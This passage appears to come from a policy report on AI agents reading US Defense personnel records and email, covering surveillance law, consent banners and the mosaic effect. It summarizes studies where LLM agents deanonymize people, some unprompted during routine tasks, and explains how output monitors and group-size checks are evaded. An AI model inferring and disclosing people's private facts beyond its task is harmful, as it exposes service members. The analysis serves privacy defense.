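Most service members and civilian employees are US persons, so the manual protects them when an intelligence component handles their information. The Army unit can't collect the captain's messages just because the captain is a soldier. But personnel get less protection than other Americans in several ways.

The order permits intelligence agencies to collect information arising from a lawful personnel security investigation, a category that can include much of a personnel vetting file. It generally bars agencies other than the FBI from physically following a US person inside the United States, with exceptions for their own current and former employees and for military members who work outside intelligence. Military service counterintelligence elements may also search military personnel without consent if an authorized commander finds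 probable cause that they are agents of a foreign power. Anyone who uses a Department computer may already have implicitly consented to some monitoring.

OpenAI's terms protect personnel even less. An agent that comes across a disciplinary file while ranking officers isn't deliberately tracking anyone, and choosing a deputy isn't surveillance in the usual sense. The February agreement also concerned classified systems, while most compromising records are unclassified. The published terms don't show whether the same limits apply to the ChatGPT models that joined GenAI.mil in August.

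Nobody can enforce the order in court. Its final section states that it creates no right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, and the manual creates none either. The captain might be able to sue under the Privacy Act, within its limits, but not for a badly tailored query. For that, the captain has to rely on internal oversight. The Department of Defense directive requires reports of "questionable intelligence activities", and inspectors general can investigate them. This oversight can lead to discipline or a change of practice, but only if somebody notices the query, and the captain would rarely know about it.

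### How often the FBI broke its search rules

The best figures on whether people obey query rules like these come from the FBI. They concern Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress enacted in 2008 to let agencies target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The targets sometimes communicate with Americans, so the resulting databases also contain Americans' messages. An FBI employee searching these databases must be looking for foreign intelligence, tailor the search, and have specific facts suggesting that the search will find such intelligence.

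The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes years of improper searches by the FBI, followed by a sharp improvement. From about 2016, government lawyers found a growing number of these searches, many by staff who fundamentally misunderstood the rule. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court held that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI began requiring written justifications in 2019, but significant violations continued in 2020 and 2021. According to a court opinion released in 2023, the FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches over several years.

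Further reforms in 2021 and 2022 required advance approval for sensitive searches and changed the software to prevent accidental ones. In 2023 the FBI added escalating penalties for employees who repeatedly broke the rules through negligence. A 2024 statute required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search about a US person and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days.

Searches about US persons fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). They rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to an FBI letter to Congress cited in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in *ODNI Releases 13th Annual Intelligence Community Transparency Report*, calls that increase slight, which is fair only in comparison with the earlier years.

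The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports a 98.9 percent compliance rate for the searches that the Justice Department reviewed after the 2024 statute. If that rate held for all 7,413 searches in 2025, about 80 broke the rules. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that most recent violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. But it had only a year of results under the new statute and wouldn't conclude that the problem was over. The FBI's internal audit office was also short of staff, and its head had left. Some witnesses worried that employees had become reluctant to run searches they should run.

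These databases hold intercepted communications and are searched by investigators, so neither the old violation rate nor the new one measures how often a personnel clerk or a clerk's agent would search improperly. The violations are still relevant to agents because many came from batch jobs, in which an employee submits a long list of search terms at once, so one bad assumption can cause many improper searches. An agent asked to check everyone in a battalion would also run many searches from one request, and its user may never see the list. The FBI now requires a lawyer's approval for a batch, and the Department could require its agents to stop for approval before searching for more than a few named people.

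The Justice Department's practice of reviewing every search would be much harder to copy. Its lawyers check several thousand searches a year, whereas agents on GenAI.mil could easily run that many in a day. Software would have to select the few that lawyers should review.

### Deliberate misuse at the NSA

Most of the FBI's violations seem to have come from confusion and carelessness, but some at the NSA, a Defense Intelligence Component, were deliberate. In a September 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA's inspector general listed 12 substantiated cases of intentional misuse of the agency's surveillance systems since 2003.

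Several cases involved spouses, partners or former partners. In one, a military member searched for six email addresses belonging to an American ex-girlfriend on the first day of access. In another, an employee looked up a foreign telephone number found in her husband's phone because she suspected an affair.

Twelve cases in about ten years is very few for an agency with tens of thousands of employees, but the figure includes only people who were caught or confessed. These cases also involved surveillance systems, which had tighter access and closer auditing than an ordinary office's shared drive, rather than personnel files. The same motives would easily apply to personnel files, though. Someone curious about an ex-partner could learn more from leave records and medical notes than from a list of phone calls, and if that person works in a personnel office, the manual's requirement to audit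 queries normally doesn't apply.

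## Government email and monitoring-consent banners

Before logging in to a Department of Defense computer, users must click "OK" on a notice that what they send and store there is not private. This consent banner removes most constitutional objections to the government reading its employees' email. The Department wrote the current version in 2008, long before AI agents could search a mailbox. The banner doesn't specify which employees, or whose AI agents, may read the email.

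### What users agree to

The wording comes from a memo of May 9, 2008, in which the Department of Defense (2008) ordered all its information systems to show the same banner. Users consent to these conditions:

- The government routinely intercepts and monitors communications on the system.
- It may inspect and seize stored data at any time.
- It may disclose or use communications and data for "any USG authorized purpose" (USG stands for US government).
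- Passwords and other access controls are there to protect the government's interests, not the user's privacy.

The banner lists six purposes of monitoring: penetration testing (staged attacks to find weaknesses), communications security, network operations and defense, personnel misconduct, law enforcement, and counterintelligence. The list is open-ended because it begins "including, but not limited to".

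The one exception is that users don't consent to investigators searching the content of privileged communications with their lawyers, psychotherapists or clergy. The longer user agreement that account holders sign narrows this exception by letting the government capture these messages and letting the staff who run and defend the network examine them despite the privilege. But the user's consent doesn't allow anyone to use them in a misconduct, criminal or counterintelligence investigation. Users should take reasonable steps to identify privileged messages, though they don't lose the privilege if they forget.

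The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8500.01* (2014), an instruction on cybersecurity amended in 2019, requires the banner at log-in and the matching text in every user agreement. The official wording is on the Department's websites, not in the instruction, so officials could change it without reissuing the instruction. They don't appear to have changed it. The Department's security requirement for operating systems, copied in stigaview's *SRG-OS-000023-GPOS-00006*, repeats the 2008 text.

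### Privacy in a government workplace

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, including searches of its own employees. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), officials at a state hospital searched a psychiatrist's office and took personal items. The Supreme Court's lead opinion accepted that public employees can reasonably expect some privacy at work, but said that office practices and regulations can reduce that expectation. A public employer doesn't need a warrant to search for an ordinary work reason or to investigate misconduct on the job. The search only has to be justified at the start and reasonable in scope.

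*City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010) applied this test to electronic messages. A California police department issued pagers to some officers, and Sergeant Jeff Quon kept exceeding the monthly limit on texts. The chief ordered a review of two months of messages to find out whether the limit was too low for police work. Many of Quon's messages were personal, and some were sexually explicit. The Court assumed that he had some expectation of privacy but upheld the search, because it had a legitimate work purpose and the reviewers had left out messages he sent off duty.

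A monitoring warning can leave employees with no reasonable expectation of privacy. The Fourth Amendment then doesn't apply, so a court doesn't need to decide whether a search was reasonable. Holbrook (2010), in a law review article on military email, describes a federal appeals court's ruling that a CIA employee had no such expectation in files he downloaded at work. His office had announced that it would audit and monitor internet use.

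### Why *Long* and *Larson* came out differently

The leading military case on government email is *U.S. v. Long* (2006), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. A Marine Corps investigator was apparently looking into an improper relationship between Lance Corporal Jennifer Long and an officer. At the investigator's request, a network administrator retrieved Long's email from a headquarters server. The messages showed that she feared failing a drug test and had taken steps to avoid detection, and a court-martial convicted her of drug use.

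The military's highest appeals court set the conviction aside by four votes to one. Long had seen a banner, but the court thought it described monitoring to maintain and protect the system. A search for evidence of a crime therefore needed proper authorization, which nobody had obtained. Judge Crawford dissented, arguing that a person who consents to one kind of monitoring can't keep an expectation of privacy against another.

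Two years later the same court ruled against an Air Force major named Larson, who had used an office computer to arrange sex with someone he believed was a 14-year-old girl but who was actually a police detective.

| | *Long* | *Larson* |
|---|---|---|
| What investigators searched | Email on a server | Web files on an office computer |
| Evidence about access | The administrator could read users' email but avoided it as "a privacy issue" | The commander could log in to the computer and read most of the hard drive |
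| Banner | Consent to monitoring, mostly described as security work | Consent to monitoring, with a warning against illegal use |
| Where the court started | What the office did in practice | A presumption that government property isn't private |
| Result | A reasonable expectation of privacy | None |

The banners explain little of the difference between *Long* and *Larson*, since both told users they were consenting to monitoring. Holbrook points out that in *Long* the court relied on what the administrator actually did, while in *Larson* it relied on what the commander could have done. The court also did not address the distinction between work-related and criminal searches in *Larson*, even though criminal investigators had seized the computer.

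*Larson* didn't overrule *Long*. According to *Government computers and expectation of privacy* (2008), an account of the ruling on the military law blog CAAFlog, the court noted that an administrator's actual practices can support or defeat an expectation of privacy. An office that assures its staff that nobody reads their email might therefore strengthen the staff's legal position.

Accidental discoveries are easier for the government to use. In *United States v. Monroe* (2000), administrators came across an airman's incriminating messages during routine work on an email system, and the same court found that he had no expectation of privacy from those administrators. If an agent finds a message about an affair while compiling a duty roster, a prosecutor could compare the discovery to *Monroe* because nobody was looking for evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the agent, unlike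 the administrators, wasn't working on the email system itself. Such a discovery is riskier for service members than for most employees because military law can treat an affair as a crime.

### What the new banner changed

The Department had begun revising the banner because of *Long*. Officials quoted in Eielson Air Force Base's *New log-in notice to clarify computer use issues* said the revision would make sure users understood they had no right of privacy in their email. The new text addresses the court's main points. It lists law enforcement and misconduct among the purposes of monitoring, and its condition about access controls undercuts any argument based on a personal password.

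Holbrook argues that because the banner claims consent in advance to any search at any time, it may work like a general warrant, the kind of unlimited search order that the Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent. No military appeals court had reviewed the new banner when the article appeared. The argument has some force against criminal investigators, who would otherwise need authorization based on probable cause. It is weaker against an agent doing office work, because *O'Connor* lets an employer search for work reasons without a warrant, even if there is no banner.

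### Wiretap law and implied consent

The federal Wiretap Act generally forbids intercepting messages in transit, but the government may intercept them if one party has consented beforehand. If the banner counts as the Department user's consent, the government doesn't need anyone else's. A spouse who writes from a private account to a sergeant's work address would then probably have no claim, even if the spouse never saw a banner.

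Most agents read mail that has already arrived, so they don't intercept anything. The Stored Communications Act covers that mail but exempts access authorized by the email provider, here the Department. Holbrook adds that the Act doesn't let a defendant exclude evidence obtained by violating it.

DoD Manual 5240.01 gives defense intelligence components their own definition of consent, which NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) reproduces for its staff. Under this definition, consent can be implied if people have adequate notice that by taking one action they will be presumed to consent to another. The Department of Defense's older intelligence rules gave the example of entering a building where guards search briefcases. Logging in after seeing the banner fits this definition well.

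The manual allows a component to collect information about a US person who has consented. The Army counterintelligence unit that found the captain's message about debts could therefore cite the banner as one basis for collecting it. The unit would still need an authorized mission. The captain can't consent for other people, so if the message described a spouse's gambling, the unit would need a different basis for collecting information about the spouse.

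### What clicking "OK" leaves in place

The banner defines how much privacy users can expect from the government as a whole, but not which employee has a reason to read a particular message. The Register's *Employee privacy versus employer policy* (2006), a commentary on *Long*, made a similar point: workers who are told they have no privacy still don't expect a colleague to go through their files out of curiosity. Under the 2008 text, that colleague couldn't rely on the banner, because curiosity isn't an authorized government purpose.

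The banner doesn't give anyone a need-to-know. A Department memo can't override the Privacy Act, which usually still protects a reprimand after someone copies it from a system of records into an email. A signed user agreement at least puts the user's consent in writing, but a blanket clause about "any" authorized purpose is the kind of open-ended consent that the 1975 White House guidelines on the Act warn against. The agreement also can't waive the rights of other people described in a message.

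These limits protect little ordinary email, though. Most of it is unclassified, and a mailbox is seldom a system of records, because an office keeps email to do its work, not to look people up. Criminal law adds little protection. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took a bribe to search a license-plate database hadn't broken the main federal hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database. The same reasoning would probably protect an employee who, for whatever reason, asked an agent to search a mailbox they could already open.

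Email also contains things people would never put in an official file. The Department of Defense tolerates some personal use, and even Larson could send personal messages as long as they didn't interfere with his duties. A supervisor's inbox might hold a doctor's note, a complaint about a colleague's drinking, and a request for a day off to attend a custody hearing. The Department's cybersecurity instruction calls for markings and metadata on all its information so that software can protect it. But someone asking for a day off is unlikely to think of marking the request.

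### One mailbox, a shared mailbox and everyone's mail

Suppose a sergeant emailed the colonel two years ago to explain that some missed shifts were due to treatment for alcohol dependence, and asked the colonel to keep this private. How widely an AI assistant could spread the message depends on which mailboxes the assistant may search.

If the assistant can search only the colonel's mailbox, it can read only what the colonel can. But when the colonel asks for a duty roster, the assistant may search for the sergeant's name, find the old message and leave the sergeant off the night shift. The colonel may have forgotten the message, or decided long ago that it no longer mattered. If the assistant explains its choice in a note to the whole unit, thirty people learn about the treatment. As in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, mailbox permissions can't prevent this, because the assistant is allowed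 to read the message.

Suppose the colonel forwarded the message to a shared personnel mailbox that eight clerks can open. The clerk who handles awards has never had a reason to read messages about treatment, but that clerk's AI assistant searches the whole mailbox and might bring up the sergeant's message while drafting an award citation. Clerks who move to other jobs may keep their access, and so may their assistants. The Privacy Act is most likely to apply here, because if the clerks routinely look people up by name, the sergeant could argue that the mailbox has become a system of records.

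With the broadest access, the assistant has a service account that can read all of the organization's mail. In Microsoft's cloud, an administrator can let an application read every mailbox with no user signed in, and must add a separate restriction to limit it to selected mailboxes. Unless the assistant's software filters by user, a clerk who has never corresponded with the colonel could ask which sergeants have had trouble with alcohol and get an answer.

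An organization's mail can also include the mailboxes of military defense lawyers, chaplains and therapists. The banner's exception doesn't clearly cover an AI office assistant, because it concerns investigative searches. But the user agreement obliges the government to take "all reasonable measures" to protect the privileged messages it captures. An organization would struggle to argue that it had done so if it put defense lawyers' email into a search index that prosecutors' AI assistants could use.

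### Whether the banner covers a general-purpose agent

Users have arguably already consented to this, because the banner's list of monitoring purposes is open-ended and its condition about using data isn't limited to security. If the Department approves an assistant for office work, compiling a roster is presumably an authorized purpose. Software has also processed every message for years, to block spam and malware and to make mail searchable, and the Department doesn't ask for new consent each time it changes the software.

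On the other side, courts judge the scope of consent by what a reasonable person would have understood. All six purposes in the banner concern security or investigations, and courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the examples beside it. A user might expect an administrator to look through their mail after a cyberattack, but would hardly expect a clerk's AI assistant to do so while writing an award citation. A spam filter also differs from an AI assistant because it decides whether to deliver a message and doesn't tell a colleague what the message says.

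The government probably has the better Fourth Amendment argument. *Long* depended partly on a banner that described limited monitoring, and the Department has since replaced it with a much broader one. If a court still found some expectation of privacy, it would have to consider whether the search was reasonable in scope. Reading one mailbox to answer its owner's question would easily pass, but searching thousands of mailboxes to compile a roster would be much harder to defend, given that the reviewers in *Quon* read two months of messages and left out those sent off duty.

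But winning that argument would not show that the clerk's assistant may read the sergeant's message. The banner allows "authorized" uses, and the authorization has to come from elsewhere, such as a statute, regulation or order. Someone who cites the banner as permission for an agent to read a mailbox still has to identify who authorized that use and for what purpose.

### Rules on AI tools in Defense email

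The Department does not appear to have published a rule in 2025 or 2026 on which email an AI agent may read, although its cloud already includes a version of Copilot that runs inside Outlook. The nearest rule bans putting personal data into GenAI.mil, which would bar the colonel from pasting the sergeant's message into that platform. The ban doesn't cover Copilot, which can read the message in Outlook without anyone uploading it.

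Parts of the 2014 cybersecurity instruction still fit these tools, although it predates them. The Department of Defense requires its systems to record who or what accesses them, and its identity policies cover software as well as people. An assistant that reads mail under its own identity should therefore leave a record separate from its user's. The Department could also require an official to approve any agent's access to more than one person's mail, and keep the mailboxes of defense lawyers, chaplains and therapists out of shared search indexes.

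## How harmless records combine into a sensitive finding

An agent that can't open anyone's disciplinary file or mailbox may still be able to work out things people would rather keep private. Leave dates, travel vouchers, room bookings and duty rosters reveal little one at a time, but together they can point to an affair, a course of medical treatment or a search for another job. This is called the mosaic effect. US law has recognized it for decades, but mostly in rules on what the government classifies or releases to the public.

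### Compilations in classification and disclosure law

Section 1.7(e) of the White House's 2009 order on classification lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's usual standards and that the separate items don't already reveal. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Chief of Naval Operations instructed Navy classifiers to pay more attention to such compilations under an earlier order with the same test.

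An AI agent could easily produce a sensitive finding from harmless records. MeriTalk relays a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the security vendor Broadcom. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, and someone asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer would reveal military weaknesses that none of the sources identifies. If that answer qualifies for classification, an agent working on an unclassified network would have put classified information on it.

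The order offers little protection against most compromising findings, because officials may not classify subjects such as an affair. The rule also depends on a classifying official being able to review the compilation. NASA's version, *§ 1203.302* of its federal regulations, defines compilations as aggregates of "pre-existing unclassified items of information". An agent creates a new compilation for every question, and its user sees the answer before any classifying official does.

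Classifying the individual records instead would make them harder to use. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which first appeared as a 1992 article for security-classification managers, starts from the premise that classifying anything has unavoidable costs. An office that classified its leave calendar because of what someone might deduce from it would struggle to use the calendar to plan leave.

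The rules on open data protect a broader range of information. The Office of Management and Budget's *M-13-13*, a 2013 memo on publishing government data, stated that information that identifies nobody can become personally identifiable when combined with other information. The office's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025) replaced that memo but kept the idea. Before an agency releases potentially sensitive data, it must consider whether combining the data with other public data could identify a person or create a security concern. But this duty applies to public release, so the Department of Defense doesn't have to repeat the analysis when it connects an internal agent to two of its own datasets.

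Courts have also dealt with this idea, most directly in the U.S. Supreme Court case *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press group asked the FBI for the rap sheet, or criminal-history summary, of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defense contracts improperly. They argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in a list of events that were already public. The Court disagreed, seeing "a vast difference" between records found by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. It held that the FBI could withhold the summary because releasing it would destroy the "practical obscurity" of the scattered records.

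The opinion also cites a 1976 case in which law students asked the Air Force Academy for copies of its honor-code case summaries. The Academy had posted the summaries on 40 squadron bulletin boards, usually without names. The Court accepted that former colleagues might recognize a cadet from the remaining details. An agent connected to personnel records would have far more of those details than any former colleague.

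Both cases were decided under the Freedom of Information Act, which governs requests from outside the Department, so they don't restrict what the Department's own staff may compile. A lawyer could still cite them as good authority for arguing that a compilation can invade privacy even when its parts don't.

### How many facts it takes to single someone out

A fact that halves the number of people who could fit a description carries one bit of information. The Department has about 3 million people, so singling out one of them takes log₂(3,000,000), or about 21.5 bits. Three ordinary facts supply nearly all of that:

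| Fact | Narrows the field | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 3,000,000 |
| Installation | 500-fold | 9.0 | 6,000 |
| Rank | 20-fold | 4.3 | 300 |
| Specialty | 200-fold | 7.6 | 1.5 |

The 1.5 is an average over all possible combinations, including those that fit nobody. If a report describes a real person, about 1.5 other people should also fit the description, and the chance that nobody else does is e^−1.5, or 22 percent. If the report also gives the week the person started leave, and one person in 50 started leave that week, the expected number of others falls to 0.03 and the chance that nobody else fits rises to 97 percent.

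This arithmetic assumes that the facts are independent, so that each narrows the field by the same factor whatever the others are, but often they aren't. At a submarine base, a tenth of the sailors of a given rank might share a specialty, so the specialty would narrow the field from 300 to 30, not to 1.5. A submarine sonar technician assigned to an Army post might be the only one there, and the installation and specialty would be enough to identify them without the rank. The calculation therefore overstates the exposure of people who are typical of their surroundings and understates it for those who stand out.

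### From four dull records to a suspected affair

Most personnel records inside the Department carry a name or an ID number, so it is usually easy to tell whom a record concerns. Inferring something that none of the records contains is harder.

Suppose a colonel in a unit of 400 people asks an agent why the Thursday night shift is so often short. The agent looks through four sources:

1. The duty rosters show that a staff sergeant swapped out of ten Thursday shifts.
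2. The room bookings show that a lieutenant reserved a small conference room on the same ten evenings, with no other attendees listed.
3. The leave calendar shows that the two were away in the same three weeks last year.
4. The travel vouchers show that both attended a course in San Antonio. The lieutenant claimed four nights' lodging and the staff sergeant claimed none.

The agent reports that the two are probably in a relationship and that the staff sergeant arranges shifts around it. Military rules forbid many relationships between officers and enlisted members, so this finding could end both of their careers.

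The finding could also be entirely wrong. The lieutenant might be using the room to study for a degree, and the staff sergeant might coach a children's team on Thursdays and have a sister in San Antonio. The whole unit may take leave in the same weeks because training stops then. One shared cause, such as the school calendar, could explain several of the four coincidences, so they may not be independent pieces of evidence.

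The more people an agent checks, the more false suspicions it is likely to raise. A unit of 400 has 79,800 possible pairs. If ten pairs are hiding a relationship, and a suspicious pattern like this one appears for 80 percent of them and for one in 1,000 of the rest, an agent that checked every pair would flag about 8 real couples and 80 innocent pairs. About nine in ten of its suspicions would be false. A language model can also write a plausible story about any of these pairs, and a colonel who reads only one such story can't tell how many pairs the agent compared before flagging that one.

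### What researchers have managed to identify

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three classic results on identifying people by linking records. Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87 percent of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named public profiles using a handful of films. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time identified 95 percent of the people in a set of mobile-phone records.

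A rough calculation makes Sweeney's figure less surprising. An average zip code has roughly 8,000 people, spread over about 55,000 combinations of birth date and sex, so by the method used above, a person has about an 86 percent chance of being the only one there with their combination. De Montjoye's result applies more directly to the lieutenant, because a travel voucher and a room booking each show a place and a time.

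These attacks were rare because they needed neatly structured data or a skilled investigator. Language models have made both much less necessary. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix attack with agents that had only general instructions. Each agent received a few of one user's ratings, with the stars and dates blurred, and had to find that user among 1,000 rating histories. With two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded 79 percent of the time and one running Claude 4.5 succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the original hand-built method. With eight ratings, every method succeeded at least 97 percent of the time.

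In their second experiment, which was closer to office work, the researchers gave an agent two tables of ten people each, one of them anonymized, with exactly one person in both. Some tables held details such as workday start times and entries to restricted areas. The user asked for a routine analysis, such as checking whether customers who write reviews also spend more, and never asked the agent to identify anyone. Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 77 percent of these tests, o4-mini in 40 percent and GPT-5 in 13 percent. Matching is easy with ten rows, so these rates don't predict how often agents would identify people in a dataset of thousands. The tests show that an agent can identify someone while carrying out an innocent request, and that how often this happens depends heavily on the model.

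Lermen and colleagues used ordinary writing instead of tables. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then named 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 each. In a larger test, a pipeline of language models looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 forum accounts. When tuned so that 99 percent of its answers were right, it found 45 percent of the matches, compared with 0.1 percent for an adaptation of the Netflix method. The share would probably be lower for people trying to stay anonymous, who are harder to identify than people who link to their LinkedIn profiles.

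The same technique could threaten anyone in the Department who writes anonymously, such as a sergeant who answers a survey about the unit's leadership or describes a security problem on Reddit. An agent with personnel data could compare the details in the text with the career histories of everyone in the unit, a far smaller pool than 89,000.

A third group, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), started from names and employers. In *Profiling for Pennies*, they built an agent that used this information to profile 30 consenting computer scientists. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found an average of 96 facts per person in about 21 minutes, and 93 percent of them were correct. Human experts found 15 facts in 18 minutes and made no mistakes. Much of what the agent did was inference. Chen and colleagues cite the example of a blogger who complains about waiting for a hook turn, an unusual driving maneuver,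 and is therefore probably in Melbourne. Military slang can reveal a person's service or base in the same way.

Academics have unusually large amounts of public information about them, so 96 facts per person is close to a worst case. The error rate may matter more for personnel decisions, because at 7 percent, nearly seven of those 96 statements would be false on average. All three studies used public or invented data and tested models older than today's best. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on a military network. Identifiers there would make records easier to link, but the accuracy of inferences about people's private lives is unknown.

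### Why access control misses the finding

When the colonel's agent asks for the duty roster, the software checks whether the colonel may read duty rosters. It makes similar checks for the bookings, the calendar and the vouchers, and correctly approves all four requests. The suspected relationship has no file, owner or permission list, so the software can't check whether the colonel may know about it.

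In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026), who works for a company that sells AI systems to businesses, calls this problem "aggregation inference". An agent has permission to use each of several resources, but nobody has decided whether the user may see the result of combining them. Even attribute-based access control judges each request separately. Tallam adds that the agent combines the resources with a neural network whose behavior nobody has formally specified, and that the agent may choose its sources as it goes along, so an administrator can't simply list the possible results in advance.

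Splitting the work among several agents doesn't stop a user from combining harmless answers into a sensitive finding. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of someone who asks one agent for the highest salary in a department and another for the name of the person who earns it. Together, the two answers reveal that person's salary, which neither reveals alone.

Need-to-know has the same weakness when people apply it file by file. The colonel needed the roster to fix the night shift and could justify looking at the leave calendar, but nobody asked whether the colonel needed to know who might be in a sexual relationship.

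### Limits on combined queries

The most direct remedy is to restrict which records an agent may combine. For example, the War Data Platform could let an agent use leave records and travel vouchers separately but block it from joining them for a named person. Tallam recommends such rules.

Forbidding these combinations would often block useful work. Comparing vouchers with leave records, for example, is an obvious way to catch someone who claims travel pay while on vacation. Auditors would need an exemption, and their agents could then produce compromising findings. The rules would also be laborious to write. Twenty datasets make 190 pairs but more than a million combinations of two or more, so officials would have to write rules for broad categories and accept mistakes.

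Another common limit is a minimum group size. For example, an agent might answer questions only about groups of ten or more, so that it can't directly report one person's health. But suppose someone asks how many of a unit's 40 members have a medical waiver, and the answer is six. They then ask about the 39 members other than the lieutenant, and the answer is five. Both groups meet the minimum, but the difference between the answers reveals that the lieutenant has a waiver. To prevent this, the software must store each user's earlier questions and compare them with each new one. Two colleagues can still get around this check by asking one question each, unless the software checks their questions together.

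### Review of outputs

A human or software reviewer can instead check what the agent is about to reveal. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested several versions of this check in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. They divided harmless tables among agents, so that one might hold customers' names and another their purchases. An attacking model questioned the agents in turn to work out something sensitive, such as who was secretly monitoring a heart problem. The 119 scenarios also included harmless questions that required combining information in the same way.

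| How the agents decided whether to answer | Sensitive requests blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each reasoned step by step about the request | 31–39% for two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Each also estimated what the questioner already knew and wanted | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| They shared their histories, and any one could refuse | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Sharing histories gave the best balance, but about a third of the harmless tasks still failed. An office that lost that many legitimate answers would probably turn the protection off. The attacker started with a correct plan, which made the test hard for the defenders.

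An easier approach is to instruct the agent not to identify people. Ko and colleagues found that such a prompt cut Claude 4.5's identification rate in the routine tasks from 77 to 7 percent, while its task completion rate fell only from 97 to 92 percent. When the user explicitly asked it to find a named person, the prompt cut identification from 98 to 3 percent, but task completion fell from 99 to 45 percent. GPT-5's completion rate fell much less. These are good results for a one-sentence instruction, although the model won't always comply.

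Review has two further problems in an office. A human reviewer who reads the finding about the lieutenant learns it, so the review spreads information it was meant to contain. A finding can also lower someone's ranking without appearing in the answer, as with the major's disciplinary file, so reviewing the answer would not catch it.

### Separate stores and labels for findings

An agent that can reach only the duty rosters can't combine them with vouchers, whatever its user asks. Keeping records in separate stores restores some of the practical obscurity that the Supreme Court valued. Rosters and a list of who was on leave would have been enough to answer the colonel's question about the night shift.

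Separating the agents gives up most of what makes a combined platform worth building, and the January 2026 data-access memo pushes offices away from separation. The separation also has to apply to the user. If the colonel can open all four stores through four agents and paste the answers into one conversation, separating the agents doesn't stop the records from being combined.

Labels instead let the agent draw its conclusion and then control where it goes. Software often gives a document the strictest label of any of its sources, but that fails here because none of the four sources has a strict label. The label would have to depend on what the finding is about. Software could, for example, restrict any inferred statement about a named person's health, finances or relationships, mark it as unverified and delete it after 30 days.

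Tallam also wants systems to record which sources contributed to each result, so that a reviewer can trace an error. Tallam cites a monitor, built by Palumbo and colleagues, that tracks these dependencies and enforces rules outside the model. The monitor raised compliance with policy from 48 to 93 percent. A list of sources would have let the lieutenant point out that the bookings were for studying. But anyone who read the list could also learn how to repeat the inference, and a restricted label reading "relationship" beside two names reveals the finding.

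### Computer matching under the Privacy Act

Congress addressed one form of combination in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act. As the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights* explains, the law regulates computerized comparisons of information about individuals from two or more systems of records, but only for certain purposes, such as checking eligibility for federal benefits and recovering money paid in error. It also covers comparisons between federal personnel or payroll systems, which seem much closer to what the colonel's agent does.

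Where the rules apply, the main requirement, quoted in the Department of Justice's *Computer Matching Agreements and Notices*, is that an agency may disclose records for a matching program only under a written agreement with the recipient. Before an agency acts against someone because of a match, it must generally verify the information independently and give the person notice and a chance to contest it. Those steps would have caught the mistake about the lieutenant and the staff sergeant.

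But the rules have two exclusions that cover much of what the Defense Department does with its own personnel's records. According to the text that the Department of Justice reproduces, the first covers routine administrative matches that mostly concern federal personnel and matches that an agency makes using only its own systems, as long as the purpose of the match is not to take adverse action against federal personnel. The second covers matches for foreign counterintelligence or for background checks on people who need clearances. It has no condition about adverse action, so a match can contribute to the loss of a clearance without the rules' protections, though people who lose a clearance have separate rights to respond and appeal.

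The matching rules also fit an agent's searches poorly in other ways. Duty rosters and room bookings are often not systems of records, because staff look them up by date or room. It is debatable whether an agent that reads a few entries about two people is running a "matching program", a term Congress meant for bulk comparisons of whole files.

The first exclusion depends on the purpose of the match. It would not apply if the colonel had asked for evidence to discipline the lieutenant. But the colonel was filling a night shift, so the comparison probably stays outside the rules even though the result could lead to punishment. The Department could close this gap itself by requiring the same independent verification, notice and chance to respond before anyone acts on an agent's inference about a named person.

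## What AI agents do when they meet an access limit

An agent that infers from rosters and travel vouchers that someone may be having an affair has permission to read all of those records. It could still limit itself by not opening records its task doesn't require, or by not disclosing what it has read. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that models do this only some of the time, and how often depends heavily on the model, the kind of information and the wording of the request.

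### Contextual integrity

Many of the tests are based on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 idea that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (2026), a paper on leaks in conversations between agents, gives the example of a patient who may expect a physician, but not a bank's loan officer, to see their medical data. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls contextual integrity the de facto standard for reasoning about such expectations.

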